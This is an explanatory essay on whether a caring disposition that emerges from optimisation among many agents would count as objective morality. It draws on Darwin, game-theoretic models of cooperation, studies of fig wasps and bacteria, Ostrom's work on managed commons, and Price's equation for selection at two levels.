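# Could a cooperative, empathetic disposition emerge from optimisation among many sentient agents, and would it be objective morality?

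## The argument and the words it uses

Many biologists and philosophers since Darwin have held that human morality grew out of life in groups. A bolder claim, which builds on this view, is that when selection or learning shapes many sentient agents together, they will come to cooperate and care about one another, and that this caring disposition is objective morality rather than one arbitrary goal among others. The claim draws on biology, game theory and moral philosophy, so it is hard to assess without examining its parts separately.

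In a thought experiment, thirty monkeys live on an island with one eagle and not quite enough fruit. Some of them call out when they see the eagle and let hungry neighbours eat beside them, while the rest keep quiet and grab what they can. Calling is risky because the eagle hears it too. But where callers live mostly among callers, each one hears many warnings for every warning it gives, and more of its young survive. After a few hundred generations, almost every monkey calls. Perhaps they also care when a companion is harmed, since a monkey that cares will call at once, without working out whether calling will benefit it. On a second island, another troop starts with quite different tempers and tastes but ends up the same way. An observer of both islands might well conclude that the monkeys had discovered something that was there to be found, and had not merely formed a habit.

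That conclusion needs five premises:

1. When optimisation shapes agents together, under scarcity and common threats, those that cooperate do better.
2. The process gives the agents care for others, and not only cooperative behaviour.
3. Any such population ends with the same disposition, whatever goals it began with.
4. A disposition that agents reach in this way is not arbitrary, and so it is objective.
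5. An objective disposition to care is morality.

Optimisation here means any process that repeatedly keeps what scores better on some measure. Examples include natural selection, cultural selection and reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns to repeat whatever earned it a reward. The agents are sentient, meaning that they can feel, so things can go well or badly from their own point of view. Cooperation is behaviour that benefits another agent and that the optimisation process favours at least partly because of that benefit. A monkey that feeds its neighbour by accidentally dropping a fruit is therefore not cooperating.

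None of the five premises follows from the one before it. The monkeys might all call out only because each has learned that the troop drives silent monkeys away from the fruit, so that cooperating benefits each monkey even though none cares about the others. Or both troops might care, but one about every member and the other only about close kin, in which case the two troops would disagree. Even perfect agreement would not settle much, since both troops would presumably fear eagles, and few people think that fear of eagles is part of morality. And if caring troops do outlast the others, and this is a fact whatever anyone thinks or feels, a sceptic can still ask why it should give anyone a duty.

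The premises also differ in how general they are. "Cooperators do better" can be true as a tendency with exceptions, but one well-documented exception would refute "Any such population ends with the same disposition".

### Darwin's moral sense

Darwin anticipated the early part of the argument in *The Descent of Man* (1871; second edition 1874). He thought it highly probable that any animal with well-marked social instincts "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. He had long been thinking about the question. A passage from his private notebooks, reproduced by the Darwin Correspondence Project, describes animals whose sympathy is so active that "the individual forgets itself" and acts for others "at its own expense".

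Darwin's account has four steps. First, social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy with them and help them, though only within its own group. Second, memory and reflection improve. The social instincts are always present, whereas hunger or anger passes and leaves a faint impression, so an animal that can look back will feel dissatisfied whenever it followed the passing impulse instead. Swallows, for example, sometimes fly south in late autumn and leave their young to die in the nest. Darwin thought a swallow with a human memory would feel an agony of remorse when it arrived. Third, language lets the community express its wishes, and public opinion becomes a guide to conduct, though only for creatures that already care what others feel. Fourth, habit strengthens all of these influences.

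Darwin thought the social instincts came mostly from natural selection, because communities with the greatest number of sympathetic members would flourish best and rear the most offspring. He retold a story from the naturalist Brehm in which an eagle seized a young monkey that clung to its branch and screamed. The rest of the troop surrounded the eagle and pulled out so many feathers that it thought only of escape. Darwin attributed the rescue to sympathy. Although this is a single, second-hand anecdote, it contains most of the argument's elements.

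Darwin also saw the main difficulty. A tribe with many brave and faithful members would beat other tribes, but within the tribe, a man ready to die rather than betray his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature", as Darwin wrote in the following chapter. He therefore had to explain how such people became common enough for their tribe to win. He suggested that people learn that help commonly brings help in return. He called the expectation of that return a "low motive", and thought the love of praise and the dread of blame were much more powerful motives. He did not think that he could trace the process clearly.

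Darwin gives little support to the later premises. He expressly denied that every social and intelligent animal would acquire the same moral sense as ours, and gave hive-bees as an extreme case. He also took a deflationary view of duty, writing that the word "ought" "seems merely to imply the consciousness of the existence of a rule of ...", wherever the rule came from, and that in this sense a pointer dog ought to point. He came nearest to the fifth premise when he proposed to take the general good of the community as the standard of morality, and defined that good as the rearing of the greatest number of individuals in full vigour and health. But he offered this definition as advisable and possibly in need of limits, and did not claim that it followed from selection.

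In Darwin's account, the instincts that selection favoured stop at the edge of the group. People then reason that they should extend their sympathy to the whole nation, and after this only "an artificial barrier" keeps it from all nations and races. Kindness to other animals comes later still, and spreads by instruction and example. So for Darwin, the universal care that the modern argument requires comes largely from reflection and teaching, building on a much narrower instinct.

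### The argument in forum debate

The stronger premises are stated most plainly on internet forums. *Alien Axiology*, an essay on what intelligent life elsewhere would value, begins with eyes, which it says have evolved independently more than a hundred times because sensing light is useful almost everywhere. Biologists call it convergence when the same trait evolves from different starting points. The essay extends this pattern to behaviour, arguing that a species has to become more cooperative as it spreads into more environments and becomes more intelligent. It argues that scarcity does not prevent this, because a species that understands that resources are finite gets better at sharing them. It also argues that a species that preys on weaker ones invites a stronger one to do the same to it, and that aggressors eventually encounter a species able to defeat them. The essay calls this process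 a "universal value filter".

Even if that reasoning is sound, it describes restraint out of fear and doesn't require any species to care about another. The essay offers no data on how often intelligent species turn out cooperative. In a footnote, it sets aside the most awkward case, the species that humans have driven to extinction, on the grounds that most of the damage was unintentional. One reader replied that some of the examples of convergence were doubtful.

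Other writers apply the idea to machines. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a forum essay on artificial superintelligence, calls cooperation "a convergent attractor in complex adaptive systems". An attractor is a state into which a system settles from many starting points. The author, who discloses that the chatbot Claude helped structure the text, argues that training language models selects for the same properties as biological evolution, including cooperation. A related claim in forum debate concerns multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn from rewards in a shared virtual world. If the programs learn to sacrifice for one another, the claim goes, they have acquired a morality just as our ancestors did. *Attractor Basins* does at least name a result that would count against its view, an experiment in which artificial agents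 defect more as they become more intelligent.

*Morality as Cooperation Part II* presents the third premise more as a deduction than as a trend. It aims to show that where cooperation brings tangible benefits, intelligent agents "will be forced to derive a protocol for cooperating", and that universal moral values follow from first principles. But a protocol is a set of rules, and agents can follow rules without caring about anyone.

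The clearest statements of the step from convergence to objectivity come from The Philosophy Forum, a discussion site. *How Morality as Cooperation Can Help Resolve Moral Disputes* contends that evolution "merely encoded morality". On this view, morality's ultimate source is evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of which strategies spread in a population, and mathematics does not depend on anyone's biology or culture. *The science of morality from the bottom up and the top down* concludes that one can state what is "universally moral for all intelligent species". Yet a 2025 thread defending morality as cooperation, *Is there a “moral fact” about the function of cultural moral norms*, grants that the proposed moral fact concerns means and is "essentially silent" about ends. Caring about someone means wanting their good as an end in itself, and a theory that does not address ends cannot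 show that this end is the right one.

These forum texts state the idea but are not evidence for it. They are useful because they show what a person must believe to accept the whole argument, including the parts Darwin left out.

### Four distinctions

Much of the argument's appeal comes from words with two senses, the most familiar being "altruism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes biological altruism, which is defined by effects on reproductive success rather than by motives, from psychological altruism, which means caring about others' welfare and benefiting them for their own sake. A sterile worker ant that feeds the queen's brood is a biological altruist whether or not it feels anything. A man of eighty who reads to his blind neighbour out of affection is a psychological altruist, though this probably doesn't reduce the number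 of his descendants. A monkey that warns others only because they will warn it in turn, and gains more than it risked, is cooperating without being altruistic in either sense.

The second premise concerns psychological altruism, which is much harder to observe. Darwin reports that a Captain Stansbury found an old, completely blind and very fat pelican on a salt lake in Utah, and infers that its companions had fed it for a long time. Even if they had, its fat would be evidence that it benefited but would not show what the other pelicans wanted.

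Empathy can likewise occur without empathic concern. Empathy is sharing or registering what another feels. Empathic concern, which other writers call sympathy or compassion, is the impulse to help when another is in need. A bully who knows which remark will hurt registers what the victim would feel but has no wish to spare them. *Not Just for Therapy Chatbots*, an essay on compassion in AI, prefers compassion as the trait for a moral agent partly because it includes the "motivation to alleviate suffering". The distinction matters because some of the forum debate is about empathy alone. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* holds that empathy arises from the way minds learn, and *Against empathy-by-default* rejects this line of thought as obviously flawed. The first essay grants, however, that human beings, most of whom have empathy, wage war on one another and treat outsiders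 with terrible cruelty.

Darwin used the word "sympathy" for both the feeling and the urge to help, so his sentences need careful reading. He considered a theory, which he found in Adam Smith and the philosopher Alexander Bain, that the sight of another person's hunger or cold revives our own memories of it, and that we relieve the other person in order to relieve ourselves. If that theory is right, even the kindest act is a means to the helper's comfort, and there is no psychological altruism. Darwin objected that the theory cannot explain why the suffering of someone we love moves us so much more than the suffering of someone to whom we are indifferent, when the sight of either should stir the same memories.

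A disposition is a lasting tendency to feel and act in a certain way, which makes it different from a single act. A monkey that calls once, when calling benefits it, has performed an act, but it has a disposition to call only if it is ready to do so on any day. Darwin noticed that people think an act noblest when someone does it without effort, from an innate disposition, although in one way a person who must first overcome fear or a lack of sympathy deserves more credit. The distinction makes the argument harder to test, because four of its premises are about dispositions and we can observe only acts. The most useful evidence will come from cases where helping does not benefit the helper, because only then will a settled disposition and a fresh calculation of advantage lead to different behaviour.

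"Morality" has two senses, and confusing them is the most damaging mistake about words in this argument. In the empirical sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the word refers to facts about creatures, such as that they judge how one ought to behave, feel guilt and sympathy, and blame one another. In the normative sense, it refers to how we ought to live. An anthropologist can find out by survey whether a people believes in making large sacrifices for distant strangers, but not whether anyone ought to make them.

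The monkeys may not have morality even in the empirical sense. The encyclopedia treats helpful emotions and behaviour without moral judgement as only "proto-morality". Darwin similarly defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions and approve or disapprove of them, so he declined to call a Newfoundland dog moral for dragging a child out of the water.

The same caution applies to mathematical models. *A morality evolutionary game theory can model* describes how the philosopher Brian Skyrms studies justice with games such as dividing a cake. Strategies that do better than the population average become more common, those that do worse become rarer, and the modeller looks for the conditions under which everyone converges on a strategy "antecedently defined as moral". Because the modeller applies that label before running the model, the results can show that fair division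 spreads but not that it is moral.

Once the two senses are separated, the premises divide into two kinds. Three are empirical: cooperators do better, they come to care, and all such populations end up alike. Observation, experiment and modelling bear on each of these, although the claim about all populations will always rely on theory, since it covers populations nobody will ever observe. The other two premises are philosophical, and more studies of monkeys will not help settle them. Whether a disposition that agents reach by convergence is thereby objective depends on what "objective" means, and whether an objective disposition to care is morality depends on whether such a fact can establish what anyone ought to do.

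The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that there are no simple moves from explaining morality to justifying it. It also notes that if there are moral truths that people can come to know, some moral beliefs may exist because people grasped those truths. For example, people may believe that slavery is wrong because they came to see that human beings have equal dignity. Someone who explains every moral belief by selection and conditioning alone has therefore already taken a side in the philosophical dispute.

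## When competition for limited resources rewards cooperation

The first premise is that cooperators do better when agents compete for scarce resources, but in the simplest model of helping, they do worse. Suppose that one monkey can give another some fruit. Giving lowers the giver's fitness, roughly its number of surviving offspring, by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3, because the receiver is hungrier. When two monkeys meet, each must decide whether to help without knowing what the other will do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one monkey's payoff.

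| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **It helps** | 2 | −1 |
| **It refuses** | 3 | 0 |

A monkey gets 1 more by refusing, whatever the other monkey does. It therefore does better by refusing if it will never see its partner again and no one else will hear about its choice. But if both monkeys refuse, they get nothing, whereas they would get 2 each if neither refused.

Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, works out what this does to a population of cooperators and "defectors", who refuse to cooperate. On an island of thirty monkeys where fifteen cooperate and every monkey is equally likely to meet every other, his formulas give a cooperator an average payoff of about 0.45 per meeting and a defector about 1.55. Defectors leave more offspring, so cooperators become rarer until none are left. This lowers the population's average payoff from 2 when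 everyone cooperates to 1 when half do and 0 when none do, even though selection favours the higher-scoring monkeys at every step.

So the first premise is false for agents who meet at random and only once. Anyone defending it has to explain how real populations differ from this.

### Four routes out of the dilemma

Nowak describes five mechanisms that can reverse the result. One of them, selection between groups, matters most where groups face common enemies or compete with each other. The other four depend on which others an agent meets and what it knows about them.

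Kinship is the oldest route to cooperation. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, holds that selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the receiver's gain in reproductive success, *c* is the giver's loss and *r* is their relatedness, the probability that they share a gene through common descent. If the gain is 3 and the loss is 1, *r* must exceed one third. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so *rb* is 1.5 and the habit of helping them spreads. First cousins have a relatedness of one eighth, so *rb* is only 0.375, and a monkey that helps a cousin on these terms will leave fewer copies of its genes.

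In a version of this calculation that Nowak takes from the biologist Alan Grafen, each individual has a fraction *r* of its meetings with relatives that behave as it does, and the rest with random members of the population. Suppose *r* is one half and only one monkey in ten cooperates. A cooperator then has an average payoff of 0.65 and a defector 0.15. The gap of 0.5 equals *rb* − *c* and stays the same however rare cooperators are. Cooperators' advantage comes from assortativity, the degree to which agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance, and not from family feeling. Kinship is one common cause of assortativity, and the same mathematics applies to any other cause.

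Unrelated agents can cooperate if they are likely to meet again. This is called direct reciprocity, and its best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at the first meeting and then copies the partner's previous move. If the chance of another meeting is always *w*, two tit-for-tat players meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average and each earn 2 per meeting. A defector facing tit-for-tat gets 3 at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Against a tit-for-tat partner, tit-for-tat therefore earns more than defection when *w* exceeds *c*/*b*, which is again one third. If *w* is 0.9, two tit-for-tat players meet ten times on average and earn 20 each, compared with the defector's 3.

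Still, a population of defectors is stable too, because a lone tit-for-tat player gives away 1 to each new partner and gets nothing back. The share of tit-for-tat players needed for the strategy to spread depends on *w*. It must exceed about 6% when *w* is 0.9, and 50% when *w* is 0.5. Two islands with identical fruit, monkeys and chances of meeting again could therefore end up with all cooperators on one and all defectors on the other, because they began with different proportions of cooperators.

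If one tit-for-tat player defects by accident, its partner retaliates, and a long feud can follow. Nowak describes a more forgiving version that cooperates after a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, or two times in three with these numbers. A simpler strategy repeats its last move when things are going well and changes it otherwise. It sustains cooperation better than either version of tit-for-tat once cooperation is common, so which form of reciprocity succeeds depends on how common cooperation already is. In larger models, populations often cycle between constant defectors, tit-for-tat players and agents who cooperate with everyone.

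Reputation extends reciprocity to partners who will never meet again. A monkey that helps a stranger may later get help from a third monkey that saw it or heard about it. Suppose cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors. Cooperation can then be stable if *q*, the probability of knowing a given partner's reputation, exceeds *c*/*b*, so a monkey has to know the reputation of more than one partner in three. That is demanding for animals without language, and Nowak thinks only humans engage in this kind of exchange in its full complexity.

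Reputation also requires a rule for judging who deserves a good one. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, modelled selection and mutation acting on such rules and found that a simple one was robust. Under this rule, agents earn a good reputation by helping those who have one or refusing to help those who don't, and the opposite choices earn them a bad reputation. An agent that helps everyone in need therefore loses its good reputation as soon as it helps someone with a bad one. Selection in this model supports cooperation but penalises unconditional kindness, which is a reason to doubt that the process would end in universal care.

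The remaining route is through networks, where agents interact only with fixed neighbours. Cooperators can then form clusters in which they mostly help one another, while defectors at the edge have few cooperators to exploit. In Nowak's model, a random individual dies at each step and its neighbours compete to fill the gap. Selection favours cooperators when *b*/*c* exceeds the average number of neighbours. A ratio of 3 is enough on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everyone has four. The result assumes a large population in which the game has only a small effect on fitness.

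People appear to use several of these routes at once. According to *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, most network studies find that kinship predicts who cooperates with whom, but reciprocity and reputation matter about as much, and people's cooperative networks extend well beyond their families.

Together, the four rules support a weaker form of the first premise. Cooperators do better when their help goes often enough to others who also help. None of the rules requires scarcity, although the original argument treats it as one of the pressures that produce cooperation.

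### When neighbours are also rivals

Staying near home has two opposing effects on whether helping neighbours satisfies Hamilton's rule. If young animals settle close to where they were born, their neighbours will tend to be relatives, so they can help kin without having to recognise them. But those neighbours also compete with them for food and nesting places. In *Altruism in viscous populations*, Taylor (1992) examined how the two effects combine in "viscous" populations, whose members move little, and found that they cancel exactly in a simple model.

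In *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, Kanwal and Gardner (2022) restate the model in a form that makes the cancellation easy to follow. The population lives in patches, each with room for a fixed number of breeders. The young help one another survive, some move to other patches, and then the survivors compete for the breeding places.

Suppose each patch has ten places and one young animal in ten moves away, at no risk to itself. Their formula gives neighbours a relatedness of about 0.37. If helping has a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, it seems to favour the helper's genes, since 0.37 × 3 is about 1.1, which exceeds the cost by 0.1. But each act of help also leaves the patch with two more survivors, three gained and one lost. Each extra survivor has a 90% chance of staying, and if it stays and wins a place, there is a 90% chance that it has taken the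 place from another animal born there. The two extra survivors therefore displace about 1.6 locals, a loss of 0.6 at a relatedness of 0.37. Subtracting this loss from the apparent gain of 0.1 leaves the helper's genes about 0.5 worse off.

In this model, helping spreads only if its benefit is more than ten times its cost, ten being the number of breeders in a patch. This threshold stays the same however many animals move away. When more leave, relatives compete less, but neighbours are also less closely related, and the two effects cancel out.

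As Taylor noted in another 1992 paper, Hamilton had already remarked in 1964 that an altruistic gene would spread more slowly where each group had a fixed share of the population's reproduction. The result is also consistent with Hamilton's rule. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) points out that the rule still gives the right answer if relatedness is measured relative to local competitors. For example, a monkey that feeds one neighbour and so leaves another hungry gains no genetic advantage if it is no more closely related to the first than to the second.

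Exact cancellation depends on special assumptions. Whitlock (2011) argues that these are restrictive and that altruism often evolves more easily in more viscous populations. Kanwal and Gardner changed one assumption by making animals more likely to leave a crowded patch than an empty one, so the extra survivors go elsewhere instead of crowding out relatives. If half of those that leave die on the way, their formula lowers the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for altruism to evolve in a patch of ten breeders from 10 to about 2.7. Their simulations also showed more potential for altruism where animals moved less.

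Male fig wasps live in conditions close to the worst for the evolution of helping between relatives. In many species they have no wings and must mate inside the fig where they hatch, before the females fly away, so they compete for mates only with males in the same fruit. In some species the males have armoured bodies and huge jaws, and tear off one another's limbs and heads. West, Pen and Griffin explain in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* why being brothers should not reduce the fighting. If a male spares his brother, the brother's extra matings come, on average, at the expense of another male who is just as closely related.

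Biologists tested this prediction on 25 species from Malaysian figs. They collected the males after the females had left and scored their injuries, from half a point for a lost antenna to 8 for the most severe. They estimated relatedness from the proportion of males among the offspring, since mothers that share a fig with fewer other mothers lay relatively fewer sons. After they allowed for common ancestry between species, relatedness explained only 6% of the variation in average injury, which could easily be chance. The number of females in the fig explained 28%, with males fighting less where there were more females.

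The study fits Taylor's reasoning, but it isn't conclusive. It measured relatedness indirectly, and only sixteen independent comparisons remained after the correction for ancestry, so it could have missed a modest effect of kinship. In *Fighting in fig wasps*, Cook, Reuter and colleagues list other possible explanations, including that brothers may rarely share a fig or may be unable to recognise each other.

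Bacteria allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can vary relatedness and competition separately. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, releases molecules called siderophores that capture scarce iron. Making them uses up a bacterium's own resources, but any bacterium nearby can use the iron they capture. In one experiment, biologists mixed a normal strain, which cooperates by making the main siderophore, with a mutant "cheat" that does not make it. The normal strain forms green colonies and the mutant white ones, so the biologists could count each by colour.

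They divided each population among twelve tubes and started with equal numbers of the two strains. They founded each tube with one clone for high relatedness and two for low relatedness. For global competition, they mixed all the tubes together before choosing the next round's founders, so tubes that had grown well contributed more of them. For local competition, every tube contributed the same number of founders, however well it had grown. They ran each of the four combinations four times, for six rounds, or about 42 bacterial generations.

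Cooperators increased significantly only when relatedness was high and competition was global. Cheats increased in two of the other three combinations, and there was no significant change in the third. Relatedness also made less difference when competition was local, as the theory predicts. These two factors and their interaction accounted for 94% of the variation in how common cooperators were at the end. The result bears only on behaviour, but it shows that sharers can become more or less common depending on whom they compete with.

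The supply of resources also affects cooperation. In *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2008) grew a related species, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, on five strengths of nutrient broth, from one eighth of the standard concentration to double. Some of these bacteria make a glue that takes resources to produce but lets the group float at the surface, where there is oxygen. After sixteen days, the glue-makers formed a larger share of the population where food was more plentiful.

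To find out why, Brockhurst and colleagues shook the tubes so that no surface film could form and the glue gave no benefit. The glue-makers' growth fell behind less in the richer broth, apparently because a well-fed cell loses less by diverting some of its food to the group's needs. In a separate experiment with siderophores, more food also helped cooperators against cheats, but the cooperators never overtook the cheats because all the competition took place within one population.

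For the monkeys, hunger can raise the cost of sharing. If the cost rises from 1 to 2 while the benefit stays at 3, Hamilton's rule favours helping only when relatedness is above two thirds, so helping even a full sibling is no longer favoured. But scarcity can also make cooperation more valuable, when cooperation provides the scarce resource. Brockhurst and colleagues varied food that the bacteria could obtain without cooperating, and they expect that supplying more oxygen instead would have made the surface film less useful. Whether scarcity favours cooperators therefore depends on what is scarce, and the premise needs to specify this.

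### The shared pasture

When everyone draws on one scarce supply, the temptation is instead to take too much. Suppose ten herders share a pasture that is already full. Adding a cow would bring its owner a net gain of 1 unit, but the other nine herders would each lose a third of a unit in grazing, 3 units in all. Each herder does better by adding a cow, but if all ten do so, each gains 1 unit from their own cow and loses 3 to the others' cows. A herder who cooperates by not adding a cow gives up 1 unit and saves the others 3, the same amounts as in the monkey's gift of fruit.

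The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), which *Social evolution theory for microorganisms* describes as the classic account of why selfish interests undermine cooperation in groups. Fisheries have the same structure, with the added difficulty that if one boat leaves a fish, another may catch it the same day. As stocks fall, a fisher who holds back has less reason to expect any fish to be left next year, so scarcity can speed up the collapse.

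Yet some communities have managed pastures, forests and fisheries for generations. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared many such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and identified features that the lasting ones tended to share. The resource has clear boundaries, as does the group allowed to use it. The rules suit local conditions, and the people affected can help change them. Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and there are inexpensive ways to settle disputes. Outside governments accept the users' right to organise, and larger systems are managed in layers.

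One of her cases is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers had quarrelled, sometimes violently, over the best spots. They listed fishing sites, spaced so that nets at one would not block fish from the next. Each September the licensed fishers drew lots for a starting site, and each boat then moved one site along every day of the season, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. The system was easy to enforce because a fisher whose turn it was at a good site would arrive early and object if someone else's net was there.

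Much of this can be put in Nowak's terms. When membership is clear, the same people are likely to meet again, and monitoring makes their conduct known. Penalties reduce the gain from cheating, but Nowak does not count punishment as a separate mechanism, because the models that include it already rely on reputation, networks or competition between groups. Punishing is also a burden, which a selfish agent would rather leave to others.

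Ostrom's cases support the view that people can restrain themselves under scarcity, although they do so through institutions that other communities failed to build. The cases offer less support for universal concern, because rules about who may fish also exclude people.

### Many stable bargains

When agents meet often, remember one another and can respond to cheating, many different kinds of cooperation can be stable. The folk theorem says, roughly, that if players are likely enough to meet again, almost any pattern of play can be stable as long as it leaves each of them better off than they could ensure on their own. The simplest proofs use what Nowak calls trigger strategies, in which a player keeps to an agreed pattern and withdraws cooperation if the other player departs from it.

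An unequal bargain between two monkeys shows how little the theorem rules out. After each meeting there is a 90% chance that they will meet again. The younger monkey helps every time, while the older one helps only at every other meeting, starting with the first. If either breaks the pattern, both stop helping for good. The younger monkey can expect a total payoff of about 5.8 and the older one about 24.7, compared with 20 each from an equal exchange.

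The younger monkey still has no reason to rebel. Refusing would get it at most a single payoff of 3 and nothing afterwards, and at any point in the relationship it can expect more by carrying on. The older monkey has no reason to offer better terms either. Their arrangement is stable and both gain from it, though it is unfair and produces less in total than equal exchange would. Never helping at all is also stable.

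Something else must determine which of these bargains a population reaches. It might be the initial proportion of cooperators, the rule by which agents judge one another, or which monkey was strong enough to set the terms when they first met. Any of these could differ between two islands. An observer who found both troops sharing fruit would know that each had reached a stable arrangement, but would have to watch who gave and who received before concluding that the arrangements were the same.

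## What shared enemies add

The first premise includes common threats as well as scarcity, and the monkeys on the island could face three different kinds. An eagle may hunt them, a rival troop may want their fruit trees, or a member of their own troop may take fruit and give nothing back. Each of these enemies can make cooperation beneficial, but in different ways, and they favour different dispositions.

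### Predators and natural hazards

*Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews the literature on the "common-enemy effect", the increase in cooperation that comes from facing a shared enemy, which can be nature, an individual or a group. One explanation it covers is that a threat can make each agent's help more critical, which fits the eagle well.

*Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs* (De Jaegher, 2019), by the same economist, makes this precise with a model of shared defence. Suppose two monkeys share a fruit tree worth 8 to each of them. Each can guard one side of it, which reduces its own payoff by 5. Each attack hits a side at random, and in the simplest version a single attack on an unguarded side ruins the tree for both. If only one monkey guards, the tree has a one in two chance of surviving one attack and a one in four chance of surviving two, so it is worth 4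 or 2 to each monkey on average. The table gives one monkey's payoff.

| | One attack, the other guards | One attack, the other doesn't | Two attacks, the other guards | Two attacks, the other doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **It guards** | 3 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| **It doesn't** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With one attack, this is the prisoner's dilemma again, and a monkey does better by not guarding, whatever its partner does. With two attacks, a monkey whose partner guards gets 3 by guarding too and only 2 by leaving its side open, so it does better by guarding even if the two are unrelated and will never meet again.

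The second attack makes cooperation possible but not certain. It also lowers the payoff for guarding alone from −1 to −3, and if nobody else guards, no monkey has a reason to start. With these numbers, guarding is the better choice only if more than three quarters of possible partners guard. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

*By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016) describes two effects of a harsh environment. An agent has little to gain by abandoning a partner that cooperates (the boomerang effect), and little to gain by cooperating with one that doesn't (the sucker effect).

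Which effect matters more depends on how much guarding subtracts from a monkey's payoff. If it subtracts 3 instead of 5, a monkey facing one attack does better by guarding, whatever its partner does. A second attack lowers the payoff from guarding alone to −1, so a population where nobody guards becomes stable, and guarding dies out if fewer than a quarter of the monkeys do it. A stronger threat can therefore undermine cooperation when guarding subtracts little, even though it can rescue cooperation when guarding subtracts more.

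Inequality can make cooperation collapse completely. Suppose a monkey again loses 5 by guarding, but the stronger monkey takes 90% of the fruit, making the tree worth 14.4 to it and 1.6 to its partner. The weaker monkey has too little at stake to guard. With one attack, the stronger monkey guards alone, because a one-in-two chance of saving its share is worth 7.2. With two attacks, the chance falls to one in four, which is worth only 3.6, so neither monkey guards.

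*High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (De Jaegher, 2020) examines groups that get a benefit only if enough members help. Suppose groups have seven members, and the benefit to each is twice what a helper gives up. If one helper is enough, about 11% of the population ends up helping. If the group needs two to six helpers, helping dies out, because it is worthwhile only when the chance that one member's help will be decisive exceeds 50%, and that chance is never more than about 40%. If all seven must help, a population of helpers is stable, because one absentee would deprive everyone of the benefit, but helping takes hold only if more than about 89% of the population helps at the start.

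It also matters whether the enemy can see who is unguarded. In De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012), *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, a natural hazard strikes at random, while an intelligent attacker looks for whoever has taken no precautions. With one random attack on the tree, a shirker whose partner guards still has a one in two chance of keeping its fruit. An eagle that can see which side is open will always attack there, so the shirker gets 0 instead of the 3 it would have got by guarding. The eagle's eyesight therefore gives the monkeys a reason to cooperate, and the eagle would do better if it could commit to attacking at random.

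Observations and experiments broadly support the common-enemy effect. In *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation*, Andras, Lazarus and Roberts (2007) report that cooperation tends to flourish in harsher or less predictable environments, with examples from alpine plants to monkeys. In an experiment by Lojowska and colleagues (2022), people under threat of electric shocks contributed more to a common fund, and fewer of them free-rode. An exploratory analysis found that the increase came from people who were already inclined to help, which suggests that the threat strengthened an existing disposition more than it created a new one.

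Communication makes it easier for cooperation to get started. In the simulated stag hunts in *Dying to cooperate* (Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page, 2021), only cooperative foragers survived the harshest environments, but in favourable ones they were worse off when they failed to coordinate. When the agents could tell one another what they intended to hunt, cooperators did better than individualists in almost every environment.

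Predators and hazards therefore support the first premise better than scarcity does, if enough agents cooperate at the start or can agree to do so. But the monkeys in these models guard the tree because each would otherwise lose its own fruit. Biologists call this by-product mutualism, and it involves no sacrifice and no concern for the other monkeys.

### Rival groups and selection at two levels

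Competition with a rival troop could favour real sacrifice, as Darwin suggested with his tribes of brave and faithful men. Selection then works against altruists within each group but favours groups with more of them.

Suppose there are two troops of ten monkeys. Altruists defend their troop's land at some risk to themselves. The more altruists a troop has, the more young each member has, but an altruist always has one fewer than a selfish monkey in the same troop.

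| | Troop A | Troop B | Both troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruists at the start** | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| **Young per altruist** | 5 | 2 | 4.4 on average |
| **Young per selfish monkey** | 6 | 3 | 3.6 on average |
| **Altruists among the young** | 40 of 52 (77%) | 4 of 28 (14%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

Altruists become rarer in each troop and yet more common overall, because most of them live in the troop that has more young.

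An equation by the population geneticist George Price separates the two effects:

*w̄* Δ*p* = Cov(*wⱼ*, *pⱼ*) + E(*wⱼ* Δ*pⱼ*)

Here *p* is the altruists' share of the whole population and *w̄* is the average number of young, while *pⱼ* and *wⱼ* are the same quantities for a single group. The covariance, Cov, measures how far groups with more altruists also have more young. E averages the change in the altruists' share inside each group, weighting each group by its number of young.

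In the example, Troop A's share of altruists is 0.3 above the average and its number of young is 1.2 above, while Troop B is equally far below on both. The covariance is therefore 0.3 × 1.2, or 0.36. Subtracting the loss of 0.16 inside the troops leaves 0.20. Dividing that by the average of 4 young gives 0.05, which is the rise in the altruists' share from 50% to 55%.

The equation holds for any population, so it cannot show that altruism will spread. If each troop had started with five altruists, the covariance would have been zero and the altruists' share would have fallen to about 44%. Even in the original example, their gain would not last. If the young mixed freely, the troops would become alike, and if they never mixed, the altruists' share would keep falling inside both. Altruism can keep spreading only if something keeps making the groups different.

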